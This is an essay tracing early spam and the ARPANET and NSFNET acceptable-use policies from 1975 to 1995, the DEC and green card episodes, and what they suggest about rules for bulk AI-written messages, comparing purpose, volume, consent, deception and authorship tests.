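# What early spam and the ARPANET and NSFNET acceptable-use policies teach about governing bulk AI-generated text

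## The networks, the spam and the AI text being compared

An acceptable-use policy is a network operator's written rules for what people may use its network for. The operators of ARPANET and NSFNET, publicly funded American computer networks that predated the commercial internet, used such policies to keep commercial traffic out. Spam, or unsolicited bulk messages, spread anyway. It now makes up nearly half of all email, or about 160 billion messages a day, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* in Issues in Science and Technology. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have since made readable text cheap to produce in any quantity, and the people who run inboxes, websites and public offices now face what looks like a similar problem.

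### ARPANET, NSFNET and Usenet

The Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, paid for ARPANET and connected its first computers in 1969. The Defense Communications Agency took over running it in 1975, and the network closed in 1990. Few people had access. *NSFNET*, the final report on the later network, includes an estimate by Mike Roberts, vice-president of a university computing consortium, that only about half of the large American research universities were connected. Those who did have access tended to know one another. Jon Postel, one of the network's engineers, wrote a memo about junk mail in 1975. According to Salon's *Spam gives the Internet meaning* (2013), he expected the trouble to come from malfunctioning software, which a phone call to the other site would fix.

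NSFNET began in 1986 as a network linking five supercomputer centres and an atmospheric research centre. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds academic research, paid for it. Traffic had overloaded the network by mid-1987, so NSF commissioned a faster one from Merit Network, a consortium of Michigan universities. IBM supplied the computers, and MCI, a telephone company, supplied the lines. NSF contributed $57.9 million over seven and a half years, and the state of Michigan contributed $5 million.

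In NSFNET, campus networks connected to regional networks, and a national backbone linked the regional networks. NSF's policy governed the backbone, so a regional network could sign up a car manufacturer as a customer but could not send that customer's purely commercial traffic across the country on NSF's lines. By April 1995 the backbone linked 50,766 networks, up from 217 in July 1988. It shut down at midnight on 30 April 1995. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) recounts how several backbones joined at exchange points replaced it.

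Usenet was a discussion system that ran over whatever connections its members had. Two graduate students at Duke University, Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, started it in 1979 with a student at the University of North Carolina, using telephone modems. People posted messages to "newsgroups" sorted by subject, and each computer passed copies on to its neighbours. Duke Today's *A Piece of Internet History* (2010) reports that Usenet eventually had more than 120,000 newsgroups.

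Nobody owned Usenet. Each site's owner paid for its machine and connection, and Salzenberg (1999) wrote in *What is Usenet?*, an introduction that volunteers regularly reposted for newcomers, that no administrator had any real control over any site but their own. Most sites had no public funding, and by the late 1990s most were commercial. Custom restrained advertising, which users tolerated if it was infrequent and informative. Usenet has no closing date, though Duke switched off its own server on 20 May 2010 and Google stopped carrying new Usenet posts on 22 February 2024. By then, according to Google's explanation, quoted in SC Media's *Google bolsters anti-spam efforts with end of Usenet support in Groups*, much of what still circulated was file sharing and spam.

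### How an email arrives, and who pays for it

An email passes through at least two computers on its way from one person to another.

1. The sender's mail program hands the message to an outgoing mail server, which usually belongs to the sender's employer or internet provider.
2. That server looks up, in the internet's public directory of names, which machine accepts mail for the part of the address after the @ sign.
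3. It connects to that machine and states whom the message is from and whom it is for.
4. The receiving server accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it takes the text and stores it until the recipient opens the mailbox.

The original design did not require the sending server to prove its identity at the third stage. The receiving machine accepted the stated sender without checking, as a post office accepts a return address. The exchange also involves no payment. A sender with a million addresses writes the text once and has a program repeat the exchange, and each further message uses a tiny amount of machine time on a connection the sender has already paid for. Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, calls the cost "infinitesimal" compared with that of reaching the same people by traditional means.

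Bulk sending pays when the conversion rate (the share of messages that end in a sale), multiplied by the profit on a sale, exceeds the cost of one message. If the profit on a sale is $20, a sender of printed letters at 50 cents each needs one recipient in 40 to buy to break even. At a thousandth of a cent per email, one in two million is enough, and the other 1,999,999 people get a message they have no use for.

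Those people, and the companies that run their mail servers, bear the rest of the burden. Today it is mostly storage, filtering and attention, but it used to be money. Salon reports an estimate by Finn Brunton, a technology scholar who wrote the standard history of spam, that European Usenet readers in the 1980s may have paid as much as six dollars a minute to download messages at 300 characters a second. At that rate, a 2,000-character advertisement would have taken about seven seconds to download and cost its reader nearly 70 cents.

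### What makes a message spam

The classic definition of spam, in the Internet Society's *Improving Technical Security* (2014), is a message that the recipient did not ask for and the sender sent in bulk. Brunton's account uses two different criteria, which Issues in Science and Technology restates as violations of salience and quantity. Spam violates salience by exploiting a channel for a purpose other than the one its users keep it for, and quantity by arriving in volumes that push the system towards the limits of its capacity. Brunton defines it in one line as "the use of information technology infrastructure to exploit existing aggregations of human attention." James Grimmelmann, a legal scholar who reviewed Brunton's book for Jotwell in 2013, points out that this definition fits any medium but still requires technology, because sending in bulk depends on cheap copying.

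Brunton's two marks of spam could be applied to AI text because neither depends on email, on selling or on who wrote the words. The drawback is that what counts as misusing a channel's purpose varies from channel to channel. In *Spam*, the technology scholar describes how two researchers, Cormack and Lynam, tried to sort the internal email of Enron, an energy company whose messages a US regulator had published after its collapse. They marked stock tips, betting pools and religious bulk mail as spam, and later suspected that they had been wrong. All of that would have been junk at a computer science department, but Enron was a Texan firm with a strongly Christian and sports-minded staff, who quite possibly wanted to read it.

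Some writers drop the quantity condition. Ferrara counts as spam any undesired content that someone injects into a system to steer people's behaviour to the spammer's advantage, including a single, carefully aimed message that impersonates a bank. This definition is reasonable for surveying online abuse but less useful for judging rules about volume, because one such message is a problem for fraud law whether or not anyone can send a million of them.

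### Bulk AI text

Bulk AI text is text that language models write and that people send or publish in large quantities, with little human work per item. Three everyday cases:

- A sales tool writes 50,000 emails, each of which mentions the recipient's employer and job title.
- A shopkeeper on a large retail site orders 300 five-star reviews of a kettle, no two worded alike.
- A campaign group offers its supporters a button that composes and files a fresh objection to a building plan.

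Bulk AI text need not be spam. A weather service that generates a forecast for every village in a country, for people who signed up, passes both of Brunton's tests. The building-plan letters are harder to classify, because planning offices invite objections from the public and only the number of letters is unusual.

Nobody seems to have a firm figure for how much AI-generated text there is. Issues in Science and Technology cites an estimate that 30–40% of all text online comes from AI, but attributes it only to "some experts", which is too vague to rely on.

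AI text resembles spam least in how it is written. Brad Templeton, a board member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, once argued that mass mailing was the whole of the spam problem. *Proto-Spam* (Paloque-Bergès, 2010) quotes him as saying that personally written mail, however annoying, "can never mathematically be a problem". Someone who spends five minutes on each message can write only 96 in an eight-hour day. Because human effort limited the number of messages, one composed for a particular reader was good evidence that its sender could not be writing to many others.

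Language models break that link. The 50,000 sales emails in the example above are each composed individually. Templeton's argument still holds if "personally written" means that a person spent time on the message, but a recipient can no longer tell that from the text. Spammers had been working towards this for years. By 2013 Brunton was describing hijacked computers that sent hundreds of messages a minute, each one unique. But much of the variation in earlier machine-made spam came from gibberish or chopped-up novels, which might fool a filter but not a reader. Paid reviewers wrote readable prose, but they often posted near-duplicates to save work, and Ferrara describes how researchers used those duplicates to train detection software. With a language model, reviewers no longer need to reuse text to save work.

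### The argument from spam to AI text

The argument that early spam foretells what will happen with bulk AI text comes down to four steps.

1. A norm bans commercial use of a shared network.
2. The ban fails to stop bulk mail.
3. Senders move to hijacked machines and organise themselves as an industry.
4. A few technical and legal levers then contain it.

The levers have contained spam only in the sense that they keep most of it away from readers. Spammers still send 160 billion messages a day.

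The outline resembles Brunton's division of the story into three periods. In the first, a long period up to 1995, people who shared scarce resources improvised rules. From then until 2003, spam could pass for a business. After that, it was criminal and heavily automated. The outline matches Brunton's division only loosely in two places, and both matter for what follows.

The historical record shows little about how NSFNET's ban on commercial traffic would have fared against a mature spam industry, because the two barely overlapped. In 1994 the lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel advertised their immigration services to more than 5,500 newsgroups, in what Issues in Science and Technology calls the internet's first major spam event. They did it on Usenet, where only custom restrained them. A year later the US government gave up the NSFNET backbone and lifted the ban with it, and most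 of the growth in commercial spam came afterwards.

Brunton's account reverses the last two steps, putting the first attempts at containment before industrial crime. As Grimmelmann summarises it for Jotwell, a federal law and reasonably good filters ruined spam as a reputable trade and "left the business to the criminals." If that is right, these early measures helped to bring about the criminal phase by driving out everyone who had a reputation to lose.

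People delete spam, which also limits how closely anyone can check such points. Brunton had to piece much of the story together from Usenet guides, technical memos and other scattered documents.

### Two ways to predict from it

Any forecast that AI text will follow the same course as spam rests on a single case. In that forecast, AI companies' rules would fail as the network operators' rules did, senders would turn professional and criminal, and a few controls would eventually restrain them. The sequence could recur because each countermeasure removes the senders who give up easily and leaves those willing to break more rules. But according to Issues in Science and Technology, even the history of spam could have gone differently, because the weak American law of 2003 was a political choice that displaced stronger state laws.

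Several findings would count against the sequence. AI companies' bans might keep the volume of bulk text low for years. Senders might reach industrial scale on computers they own or rent legally, without hijacking anyone's. Or the measures that worked on email might fail against text that is hard to tell from a person's.

The other way is to ignore the order of events and look for the causes. Sending is cheap, senders can hide who they are, and the burden falls on readers. Wherever all three conditions hold, we should expect a flood of unwanted content, whatever rules came first. This approach has more than one case to draw on. Ferrara dates the arrival of spam in instant messaging to 1997, in search engines to 1998, in wikis to 2001, in product reviews to 2005 and in mobile messaging to 2007. None of those channels began as a publicly funded research network with a ban on commerce, so the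 full four steps cannot be necessary. Mobile messaging, where senders have usually had to pay per text, drew millions of spam messages a day when Ferrara wrote, against billions for email. The lower volume is what these causes would lead us to expect, though the two channels differ in many other ways.

This evidence is limited because a list of the channels that spam reached leaves out any that spammers ignored. The causal reading would be weakened by a channel that had cheap sending, weak identity and burdens that fell on readers, yet stayed free of spam for years without much defence. It would also be weakened if an operator removed one of the causes, say by charging a fee or checking identities, and the volume of spam didn't change. The causal reading is vaguer than the sequence about timing and scale, which makes it easier to satisfy, so it should be tested on whether it correctly predicts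 the effect of such changes.

The two readings differ most clearly over AI companies' own rules. A company that runs its model on its own servers can record what each account asks for and usually has payment details for the heavy users, which is much more than a mail server's operator knew about a stranger in 1995. If such a company's rules work, the sequence has failed at its second step, but the causal reading can explain the result by the company's greater ability to identify its users. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. The maker has no such record of users, so under the causal reading its rules should do little.

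## Deciding what to prohibit

### Junk mail on ARPANET

Postel (1975), in *On the Junk Mail Problem*, left each receiving computer to decide what counted as junk mail and did not define the term. Each computer on ARPANET, called a host, connected to the network through a smaller machine called an IMP, which relayed traffic. A host had to read every message addressed to it, even those it would discard, so a malfunctioning host could tie up another by sending messages continuously. Postel proposed letting a host tell its IMP to refuse all messages from a particular source. The IMP could discard them on arrival, which would still keep the network busy, or forward the refusal to the sender's IMP, which would stop them there. The host would count the undesired messages from each source per unit of time and refuse that source once the count passed a threshold.

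Postel wanted hosts to be able to refuse messages from sources that were misbehaving or "simply annoying", regardless of what they were sending or why. But a refusal applied to a whole computer, so refusing a university host because of one user's runaway program would have cut off its many other users.

A rule based on counting would probably not have stopped the message that most histories call the first spam. Gary Thuerk was a marketing manager at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then the leading maker of minicomputers. He wanted to show its new DECSYSTEM-20 models to people on the West Coast, where DEC had few contacts. Thuerk told Datamation in 2004 that telephoning them all was too hard and that printed invitations were slow and expensive. But ARPANET had a printed directory of its users. Thuerk's colleague Carl Gartley typed in the West Coast addresses and those of some customers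 elsewhere, and on 3 May 1978 sent them all the same message from Thuerk's account.

Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces DEC's message in full. In the message, written entirely in capitals, DEC announced four models, two of them with "full ARPANET support". It invited readers to presentations at a hotel near Los Angeles airport on 9 May and in San Mateo on 11 May, and said that anyone who couldn't come could contact the nearest DEC office.

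Accounts differ on how many people DEC's message went to. Columbia Journalism Review's *And that's the way it was* (2013) gives 393 recipients, Guinness World Records' *Oldest electronic spam* gives 397 accounts, and Thuerk remembers 400. Smithsonian Magazine's *People Have Been Email-Spamming Since the Dawn of (Internet) Time* also cites a journalist's figure of 600. The message itself is better evidence than these accounts. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses in the header, and another 273 spilled into the body above the sales text, for a total of 593, including a few repeats. The figure of 393 may be a slip, since GoCertify's *Who Invented the Computer?* describes 120 addresses in the header and the same 273 in the body, which add up to 393. Many of the people in the overflow didn't get the first copy, so DEC sent it again. Thuerk put the whole population of ARPANET at 2,600,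 so 593 would be nearly a quarter of it.

Complaints reached the Defense Communications Agency within a day. Major Raymond Czahor, who headed its ARPANET management branch, had a notice sent to everyone on DEC's list. He called the advertisement "a flagrant violation" because the network was for "official U.S. Government business only", and asked the sites to explain the policy to their users. The agency also telephoned Thuerk's boss. A user at the University of Utah complained that the message had shut down his computer. Thuerk says that only three copies went there and that the disks were already nearly full.

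Jake Feinler, who ran the network's information centre and had forwarded Czahor's notice, followed it with a personal defence of the ban. Advertising used scarce capacity and some recipients objected, but Feinler's main reason was fairness. Many companies wanted access to ARPANET and could not have it, so a company with access could reach "a very select market" that its competitors could not. Feinler applied the same argument to job advertisements.

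Mark Crispin, a programmer at Stanford, agreed that bulk advertising had no place on the network and called the mailing an abuse of the directory. But he would have welcomed news of DEC products with more technical content and less of a sales pitch, and he asked where the line lay between that and advertising. He also predicted junk mail on other, possibly commercial networks, where no one could prevent it and the only remedy would be a command to delete it.

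Thuerk met recipients who were glad of the information, and a few of those who commented at the time found the message more interesting than the birth announcements people already mailed around. Richard Stallman of MIT, who later founded the free software movement, defended it without having received it. He wrote that "unfair" uses of the network did very little harm, and that users who disagreed with a standard shouldn't adopt it just because the authorities might otherwise impose it. The next day, after a friend had forwarded him the message, he wrote, "I eat my words." He still didn't object to advertising, but he now thought nobody should be allowed to send a message with a header that long.

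Thuerk says that the mailing led to $10 million to $12 million in sales over the following years. A profile from about 2007, carried by Zeus News, puts the figure at $13 million or $14 million. Both figures are a salesman's recollections decades later, and neither allows for customers who would have bought a DEC machine anyway. Even if he overstated the sales tenfold, about $1 million from 593 addresses was a large return on a few days' typing, and his penalty was a reprimand. He stopped sending mass mailings after the agency warned him, and told Datamation that he then wrote to people one at a time, mostly in reply to enquiries.

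### The NSFNET policy, from 1988 to 1992

NSF's rules for its backbone also restricted traffic by purpose, but NSF was mainly worried about its subsidy. *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990; RFC 1192), a report on a Harvard workshop held that March, describes two versions of the policy. A draft in force from 1988 to mid-1990 required backbone traffic to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". An interim policy of June 1990 changed the purpose to supporting research and education "in and among academic institutions" in the United States.

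A copy of the interim text from NSF (1990), dated 3 July, has eight clauses and does not mention advertising.

- Clauses 1 to 3 required all use to fit the network's purpose, described the policy as a guide to clear cases, and let NSF's project office rule on any particular use at any time.
- Clauses 4 to 6 accepted research and teaching at non-profit American institutions, together with whatever directly supported them, including work by industrial partners.
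- Clause 7 made commercial activity by for-profit institutions "generally not acceptable", subject to case-by-case review.
- Clause 8 put research at for-profit institutions through the same review.

Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls that the slight rewording of the purpose was enough for service providers to stop asking new customers what research they wanted a connection for. That may explain why NSF's website said that the policy changed in March 1991 "to allow commercial traffic", even though the written rules still restricted commercial traffic a year later. The website was quoted in a message that Grudin (2015) was replying to in the same discussion.

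NSF issued a fuller version in February 1992, which Partan (1992), in *access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, converted to plain text and posted to a mailing list. It has eleven clauses. Clause 1 reserved the backbone for open research and education, including the research arms of companies when they took part in open scholarly work, and ruled out everything else. The next eight set out what NSF accepted:

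- contact with foreign researchers, if their networks gave Americans access in return (clause 2)
- professional development and debate within a field (clause 3)
- the work of scholarly societies, university associations, government advisers and standards bodies (clause 4)
- applying for and administering research and teaching grants, but no other fundraising or public relations (clause 5)
- administration in direct support of research and teaching (clause 6)
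- announcements of new products for research or teaching, "but not advertising of any kind" (clause 7)
- traffic from other federal agencies' networks that met those agencies' own rules (clause 8)
- communication incidental to an acceptable use (clause 9)

Clause 10 barred for-profit activities, such as paid consulting and the sale of tickets to sports events. It also barred any use by for-profit institutions unless the earlier clauses covered it. Clause 11 barred "extensive use for private or personal business". As before, these rules applied only to the backbone, and NSF expected the connecting networks to write their own policies.

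NSF (1992) revised this text in a version dated June 1992, reducing clause 10 to a ban on for-profit activities, with the same exceptions. It removed the examples and the separate ban on for-profit institutions. From then on, the policy restricted companies based on what they did on the backbone, not because they were companies.

In Clause 7, NSF tried to draw the line that Crispin had asked about fourteen years earlier, and the DEC message shows how hard the clause would have been to apply. DEC was telling computer researchers about a machine with their network's software built in, which sounds like an announcement of a new product for research, but it was also inviting them to a sales presentation in a hotel. NSF defined neither "announcement" nor "advertising" and kept the power to settle such questions itself.

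This was a real obstacle for legitimate sellers who wanted to reach universities and cared about following the rules. At a March 1992 hearing, recorded in the House Subcommittee on Science's *Management of NSF Network* (1992), Mitchell Kapor, who chaired an association of commercial internet carriers, testified that there was no agreement in practice about how to apply the policy. Publishers and database companies stayed away because they could not be sure of complying. Two years earlier, Kahin had noticed that remarkably little database access was sold to universities over the network, even though such sales were permissible. Eric Hood, speaking for the regional networks, compared the policy to keeping two telephones on every desk, one for educational calls and one for commercial ones.

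### The end of the ban

NSF let connected networks use the backbone for free. Traffic was growing by 15–20% a month, according to Kahin. Commercial services could add to that load, and they could also use the free public backbone instead of buying long-distance data service from private companies.

Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, distinguished two remedies at the Harvard workshop: commercialisation, which meant letting businesses use the network, and privatisation, which meant ending the government's role in providing or subsidising it. He also raised the idea of barring email and Usenet traffic from the backbone, to give private companies a reason to build a national mail network. That would have cut traffic by about 30%, but at the rate of growth at the time, traffic would have returned to its previous level in two months.

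By 1992 NSF had loosened its acceptable-use policy as far as it thought it could. Wolff told the House subcommittee that NSF's lawyers considered the wording the most liberal that the agency's founding law permitted. Congress changed that law in October 1992. Section 4 of the *Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992* let NSF support researchers' access to networks that people used "substantially for purposes in addition to research and education", provided that the additional uses tended to make the networks better for research and education. This removed the legal reason for so strict a policy, though Congress did not repeal the policy or mention advertising. Wolff had already told the subcommittee that by the 1996 fiscal year NSF would probably give its backbone money to the regional networks so that they could buy service on the open market. The policy stopped applying when the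 backbone closed in 1995.

The ban looks like a success in the years after 1978. Templeton (2003), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam*, found no significant spam for many years after the DEC message and credits a policy that everyone knew about. Thuerk says instead that people took another 10 or 15 years to realise they could advertise cheaply by email. The small number of users must have helped too. Nobody can separate these causes now, but the record contains no wave of bulk advertising that ARPANET's managers tried and failed to stop, so the ban may have lapsed rather than failed.

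The last few years of NSFNET are less clear. Grudin visited a research institute in California in 1993, remarked that commercial traffic seemed to have begun, and heard that lax enforcement was the reason. In February 1994 a Columbia University user was still quoting the policy to other Usenet readers (karp 1994, *Advertising on the Internet*). Two months later Canter and Siegel posted their advertisement for immigration services. The backbone carried Usenet traffic, so copies of the advertisement very likely crossed it, in breach of clause 7. The two lawyers were unrepentant, and by December were claiming a thousand new clients, according to BRG's *Nervous System*. So the ban failed to deter at least one determined advertiser while it was in force.

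By then, the NSFNET policy had also stopped covering much of the internet. Private carriers could not use the backbone to connect their paying customers to one another, so they had built other links. In March 1992 Kapor counted more than 3,000 companies that could reach each other over networks with no restrictions on use. The flood of spam came later. Hambridge and Lunde (1999), in *DON'T SPEW*, called spam "a monumental problem" four years after the backbone had closed.

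The ban lapsed for reasons that had little to do with spam, so its end is poor evidence that such bans fail to stop bulk mail. The case for copying it is also weak. Feinler's fairness argument depended on rationed access and no longer applied once anyone could buy a connection. NSF worried about congestion and unfair competition because it provided the backbone for free. The one early objection that carries over to AI text is that recipients did not want the messages, and NSFNET's policy did not mention what recipients wanted.

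### Five tests and four cases

Someone writing a rule on bulk AI text today could prohibit messages by their purpose, their volume, the recipient's lack of consent, deception, or the fact that a machine wrote them. Templeton warned in 2003 that attempts to define spam always seem to "end in quagmire", because each party wants the definition to include everything it dislikes and nothing it sends. It is easier to compare definitions on fixed cases. Four will do here:

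- The DEC message was an honest commercial announcement to 593 addresses, none of whose owners had asked for it.
- A hospice emails a winter appeal to 20,000 people who have given it money before. It never asked them whether they wanted email.
- A retired engineer writes to an author whose book she enjoyed, and has a chatbot tidy up her English. She sends one copy.
- Thousands of sales pitches go out, each of which a language model has written for its recipient, with no mailing list behind them.

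Two bloggers described pitches of that last kind in November 2026. Kafasis (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox*, reported getting dozens of nonsense emails a day that offered new AI-made software to review, a line of credit, catering or dumpsters. A model can search the web for likely targets in a few seconds, and Kafasis's spam filters, which had worked well for years, were letting the emails through. Heer (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too*, added that the messages have no unsubscribe link because there is no list to leave, so Heer has to answer each sender individually to make them stop. One sender had written three times since early October, each time about a different new app. These are two people's impressions, and both inferred from the messages that AI was involved, but they are good evidence of what a rule would have to deal with.

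| The rule prohibits | DEC message | Hospice appeal | Polished letter | AI pitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purpose | Caught | Allowed | Allowed | Caught |
| High volume | Caught if the limit is below 593 | Caught | Allowed | Caught only if the rule counts messages that differ in wording |
| Lack of consent | Caught | Caught under opt-in, allowed under opt-out | Caught, unless the rule covers only bulk mail | Caught under opt-in; under opt-out, allowed until each recipient objects |
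| Deception | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Mostly allowed |
| Machine authorship | Allowed | Caught if a model drafted it | Caught | Caught |

A ban on commercial purpose gets all four cases roughly right, but it would also stop a caterer who writes once, by hand, to a company that has just opened an office nearby. And it misses bulk mail that isn't selling anything. The US anti-spam law of 2003 has the same gap because it is built around commercial messages. Kafasis received an email from an "Alexander" who was saving for a wedding and asked for a gift of any amount, with a code for paying in cryptocurrency. His email is the same kind of nuisance as the pitches, but it offers no product. Unwanted bulk messages of this kind are older than the DEC advertisement. In 1971 a user at MIT sent everyone on one of its shared computers a message that began "There is no way to peace."

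NSF's version of the purpose test prohibited much more, because it named the permitted uses and excluded the rest. Clause 5 would have kept the hospice off the backbone. The engineer's letter might have got through, because clause 11 barred only "extensive" personal use. A list of permitted uses makes sense for a channel with an agreed purpose, such as a planning office's comment page or a software project's bug tracker. Email in general has no agreed purpose, and a rule-maker who tried to give it one would be deciding what people may write to each other about.

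Volume is the criterion closest to the original meaning of "spam". According to BRG, the word was first applied to a Usenet posting in 1993, when an administrator accidentally sent 200 copies of a message to one newsgroup. No purpose test would have caught that, since it was a technical error of the kind Postel had worried about. But counting messages doesn't separate those people want from those they don't. Templeton gives the example of AOL, once the largest American internet provider, whose bulk detector blocked Harvard's acceptance letters. The hospice would have the same problem. Postel's threshold avoided it by counting only messages that the recipient did not want.

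AI pitches are also harder to limit by volume because each one is worded differently, so a rule has to count everything a sender sends to strangers, not just copies of the same text. Such a rule is easy enough to write, but there may be no single large sender for it to catch. If 5,000 people each have a tool that sends 40 pitches a day, recipients get 200,000 pitches, and a limit of 50 a day per sender catches nobody. Kafasis and Heer do not report how many messages any one sender was sending, but the person with three new apps since October sounds more like an individual with a sales tool than a spam company. Templeton noticed a criminal version of this in 2008, when spammers had switched from sending a million messages from one machine to sending one message from each of a million hijacked machines. People with AI sales tools can spread the sending in the same way without hijacking machines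 or coordinating with each other.

A consent rule addresses the complaint, which is about unwanted messages, but on its own it would prohibit far too much. It would forbid the retired engineer's letter, which the author never asked for, along with every other first contact between strangers. Templeton counted the ability to write to someone uninvited among the things that email's designers had wanted, and called such features "not bugs". A consent rule therefore needs a volume condition, and it also has to define consent. DEC's recipients had allowed their names into a printed directory, but Crispin evidently did not think this invited advertising.

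The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters most for the AI pitches. Opt-out works only if senders are few and keep lists, so that one request ends a stream of messages. Neither condition held in Heer's case. Each new sender can send one message before the recipient opts out, and if a request covers only the product in that message, the same sender can write again for each new app. A model can produce new sender names and products as easily as new pitches. An opt-out rule for AI text would have to bind the person behind the messages, for all products and from all addresses, and even then it would not stop the next 5,000 senders from writing. An opt-in rule avoids this problem, but it would stop the hospice from writing to its own donors unless the rule exempted people who had dealt with the sender before.

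Deception is the safest thing to prohibit. Honest people lose nothing by such a rule, and it needs no volume limit, since one fraudulent message is already harmful. Kafasis concluded that the wedding email was a lie after noticing that it gave no location, didn't mention the other half of the couple, and set the date for a Tuesday. A rule against deception covers that email if the conclusion is right. It doesn't cover most of the pitches, because the catering company may well exist and want the business. It also permits DEC's message, which was signed and truthful. A rule-maker could extend the definition of deception to include messages falsely presented as written by a person, but then the engineer would have to disclose that she used a chatbot.

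Machine authorship is the worst of the five tests for AI text, though it is also the most tempting. It would prohibit the engineer's letter, as well as the village forecasts that a weather service sends to subscribers who asked for them. It would allow the DEC message, and it would let the same 5,000 people go on sending pitches from templates they wrote themselves. The test is appealing because good prose no longer shows that anyone made an effort, but it would also stop the engineer, who put effort into her letter.

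### A combined rule

No single test handles all four cases, but two rules together come close. One prohibits deception at any volume. The other combines volume with lack of consent, and could read: *No one may send messages, or have software send them, to more than 100 people in a week who have neither asked for them nor dealt with the sender before, whether or not the messages are worded alike.* The DEC message breaks this rule, as does a company that sends thousands of AI pitches, even if each is written afresh. The hospice and the engineer comply with it. Nobody has to prove who or what composed the text, because the rule applies regardless.

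The rule has drawbacks too. It would catch a doctoral student who invites 500 strangers to fill in a survey, and a resident who writes to every member of a national parliament about a closing hospital. A rule-maker can exempt them, but each exemption again requires a judgement about purpose, which is as open to dispute as clause 7. The figure of 100 is also arbitrary. A lower limit would catch more students and campaigners, while a higher one would let through more of the small senders with sales tools. No limit per sender can deal with a crowd of people who each stay below it. That would require limiting what the tools can send in total, or making each message cost something.

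A recipient also cannot tell when someone has broken the rule, because each recipient sees only one message. Heer learned that a pitch was the sender's third only because the sender mentioned it. Counting the messages requires someone who can see them being sent, such as the company that runs the sender's mail server or the company whose model writes the text.

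## Enforcing a ban through network operators and volunteers

### Phone calls on ARPANET, routing on NSFNET

The Defense Communications Agency learned of the DEC message in 1978 because recipients complained, but it had little direct power over anyone at DEC. In the notice that Templeton reproduces, Major Czahor wrote that the agency depended on ARPANET's sponsors and liaisons to enforce the policy. The sponsors were the government bodies that paid for sites to be on the network. The liaisons were the network managers' contacts at each site and could speak to its users in person.

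Before the agency telephoned Thuerk's boss, Thuerk had warned him that complaints were likely, but Thuerk had not foreseen how strong they would be. The boss was a former Air Force officer, which probably helped a military agency make its point. Feinler hoped users would police themselves from then on, and thought the alternative was controls that would be a nuisance to everyone. Stallman doubted that anyone could "successfully force a site from outside to impose censorship" if the people there disagreed with it. The DEC case didn't test his doubt, because the company had far more to lose from quarreling with the Defense Department than from giving up mass mailings.

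NSF could enforce its policy on the NSFNET backbone through routing. Routers pass traffic between networks, using tables that list which addresses they can reach and through which neighbour. If the backbone's operators left a network's addresses out of those tables, that network's customers could not exchange traffic with anyone reachable only across the backbone.

*A Ridiculous Failure of Critical Infrastructure* (Brownstein, 2009) replies to a discussion in which Rick Adams, the founder of the commercial carrier UUNET, described how NSF enforced its acceptable-use policy. UUNET began selling connections over leased lines in November 1988 and exchanged only permitted traffic with NSFNET. Wolff approved each organisation personally, asking whether the connection was "to support research and scholarly pursuits". UUNET often had to ask NSF what counted as permitted traffic. A key question in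 1989 was whether it could pass email between NSFNET and CompuServe, a commercial online service. Adams believed that NSF stopped approving American networks individually in early 1990, though it kept a close watch on foreign connections.

The World, an early commercial provider near Boston, connected to the internet through UUNET in about 1991. Inbar (2009), in *Enforecment of NSFNET's Acceptable Use Policy*, recalls that its customers could not reach many parts of the internet directly because the backbone did not route their traffic. Inbar's friends there could not always open a direct chat with people elsewhere, but they could connect to some Internet Relay Chat servers, which relayed the conversation through other servers. Staff at The World's parent company blamed the NSFNET policy for the missing routes, but Inbar had no other evidence that it was the cause.

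Routing was badly suited to enforcing a rule about purpose, because a router reads the addresses on traffic and cannot identify the reasons for it. Leaving out The World's addresses cut off customers who wanted to discuss physics with a professor as well as those who wanted to sell the professor a car, while a car salesman with a university account could get through. After June 1992, when NSF rewrote the policy to restrict companies' activities rather than their status as companies, routing could not have enforced the distinction at all.

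Evidence of other enforcement is scarce. Bärwolff (2009), in *Enforecment of NSFNET's Acceptable Use Policy*, asked a mailing list of internet pioneers and historians whether NSF had ever disconnected, fined or even reprimanded a network, and how it had monitored use. NSFNET's final report did not cover the point, and Bärwolff had found only an online dictionary's statement that NSF abandoned the limits in 1994 because so many people ignored them, which gets the date wrong by a year. Inbar's recollection was a reply to Bärwolff's question, but it describes a provider that NSF kept out rather than one it punished.

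Brownstein, an NSF official at the time, suggests why NSF might not have looked very hard for violators. He calls the policy "mostly a prophylactic against political mischief". He presumably meant that a written ban protected NSF from the charge of subsidising private business, which it could do even if nobody looked for violators.

Commercial carriers got around the routing restriction by building their own path. In 1991 UUNET, its rival PSI and CERFnet, a Californian regional network, formed the Commercial Internet Exchange, which Kapor was chairing when he testified to Congress. They connected their networks through a shared router and agreed to carry each other's traffic, whatever its purpose, without billing each other. NSF still controlled access to the universities that depended on its backbone, but it could no longer keep commercial users from reaching each other.

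### The green card posting

The lawyers Canter and Siegel posted their advertisement on 12 April 1994. They offered help with a US government lottery for 55,000 green cards, or residence permits, and warned that it might be the last. Entry was free, but they planned to charge for the paperwork. Internet Direct, the small Phoenix company that provided their connection, found that the advertisement had gone to almost 5,000 newsgroups, every one its server carried. Two days after it appeared, Herbert (1994) described 5,000-odd separate posts to nearly all the newsgroups that had no moderator.

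Canter and Siegel's program posted a separate copy of the advertisement to every newsgroup, which was much worse than cross-posting it. With cross-posting, one message appeared in several newsgroups, but each Usenet server stored it only once, and a reader who had seen it in one group didn't see it again in the others. At roughly 1,500 characters a copy, 5,000 separate copies would have taken up 7.5 megabytes on each server that carried them all, and somebody who followed ten newsgroups saw the advertisement ten times.

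Readers sent complaints to the lawyers' mailbox, which Internet Direct hosted. The company reported workloads five times its previous peak and more than 100 megabytes of incoming mail, in notices that its customer George Wood collected and Burk (1994) forwarded in *Green Card Ad file (long!)*. Washington Technology's *Death of a Culture?* (1994) reports more than 35,000 messages and about a dozen system crashes. Some of the messages were threats or sabotage. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020), one Australian sent a thousand phony requests for information a day, and a 16-year-old threatened to burn down the law firm.

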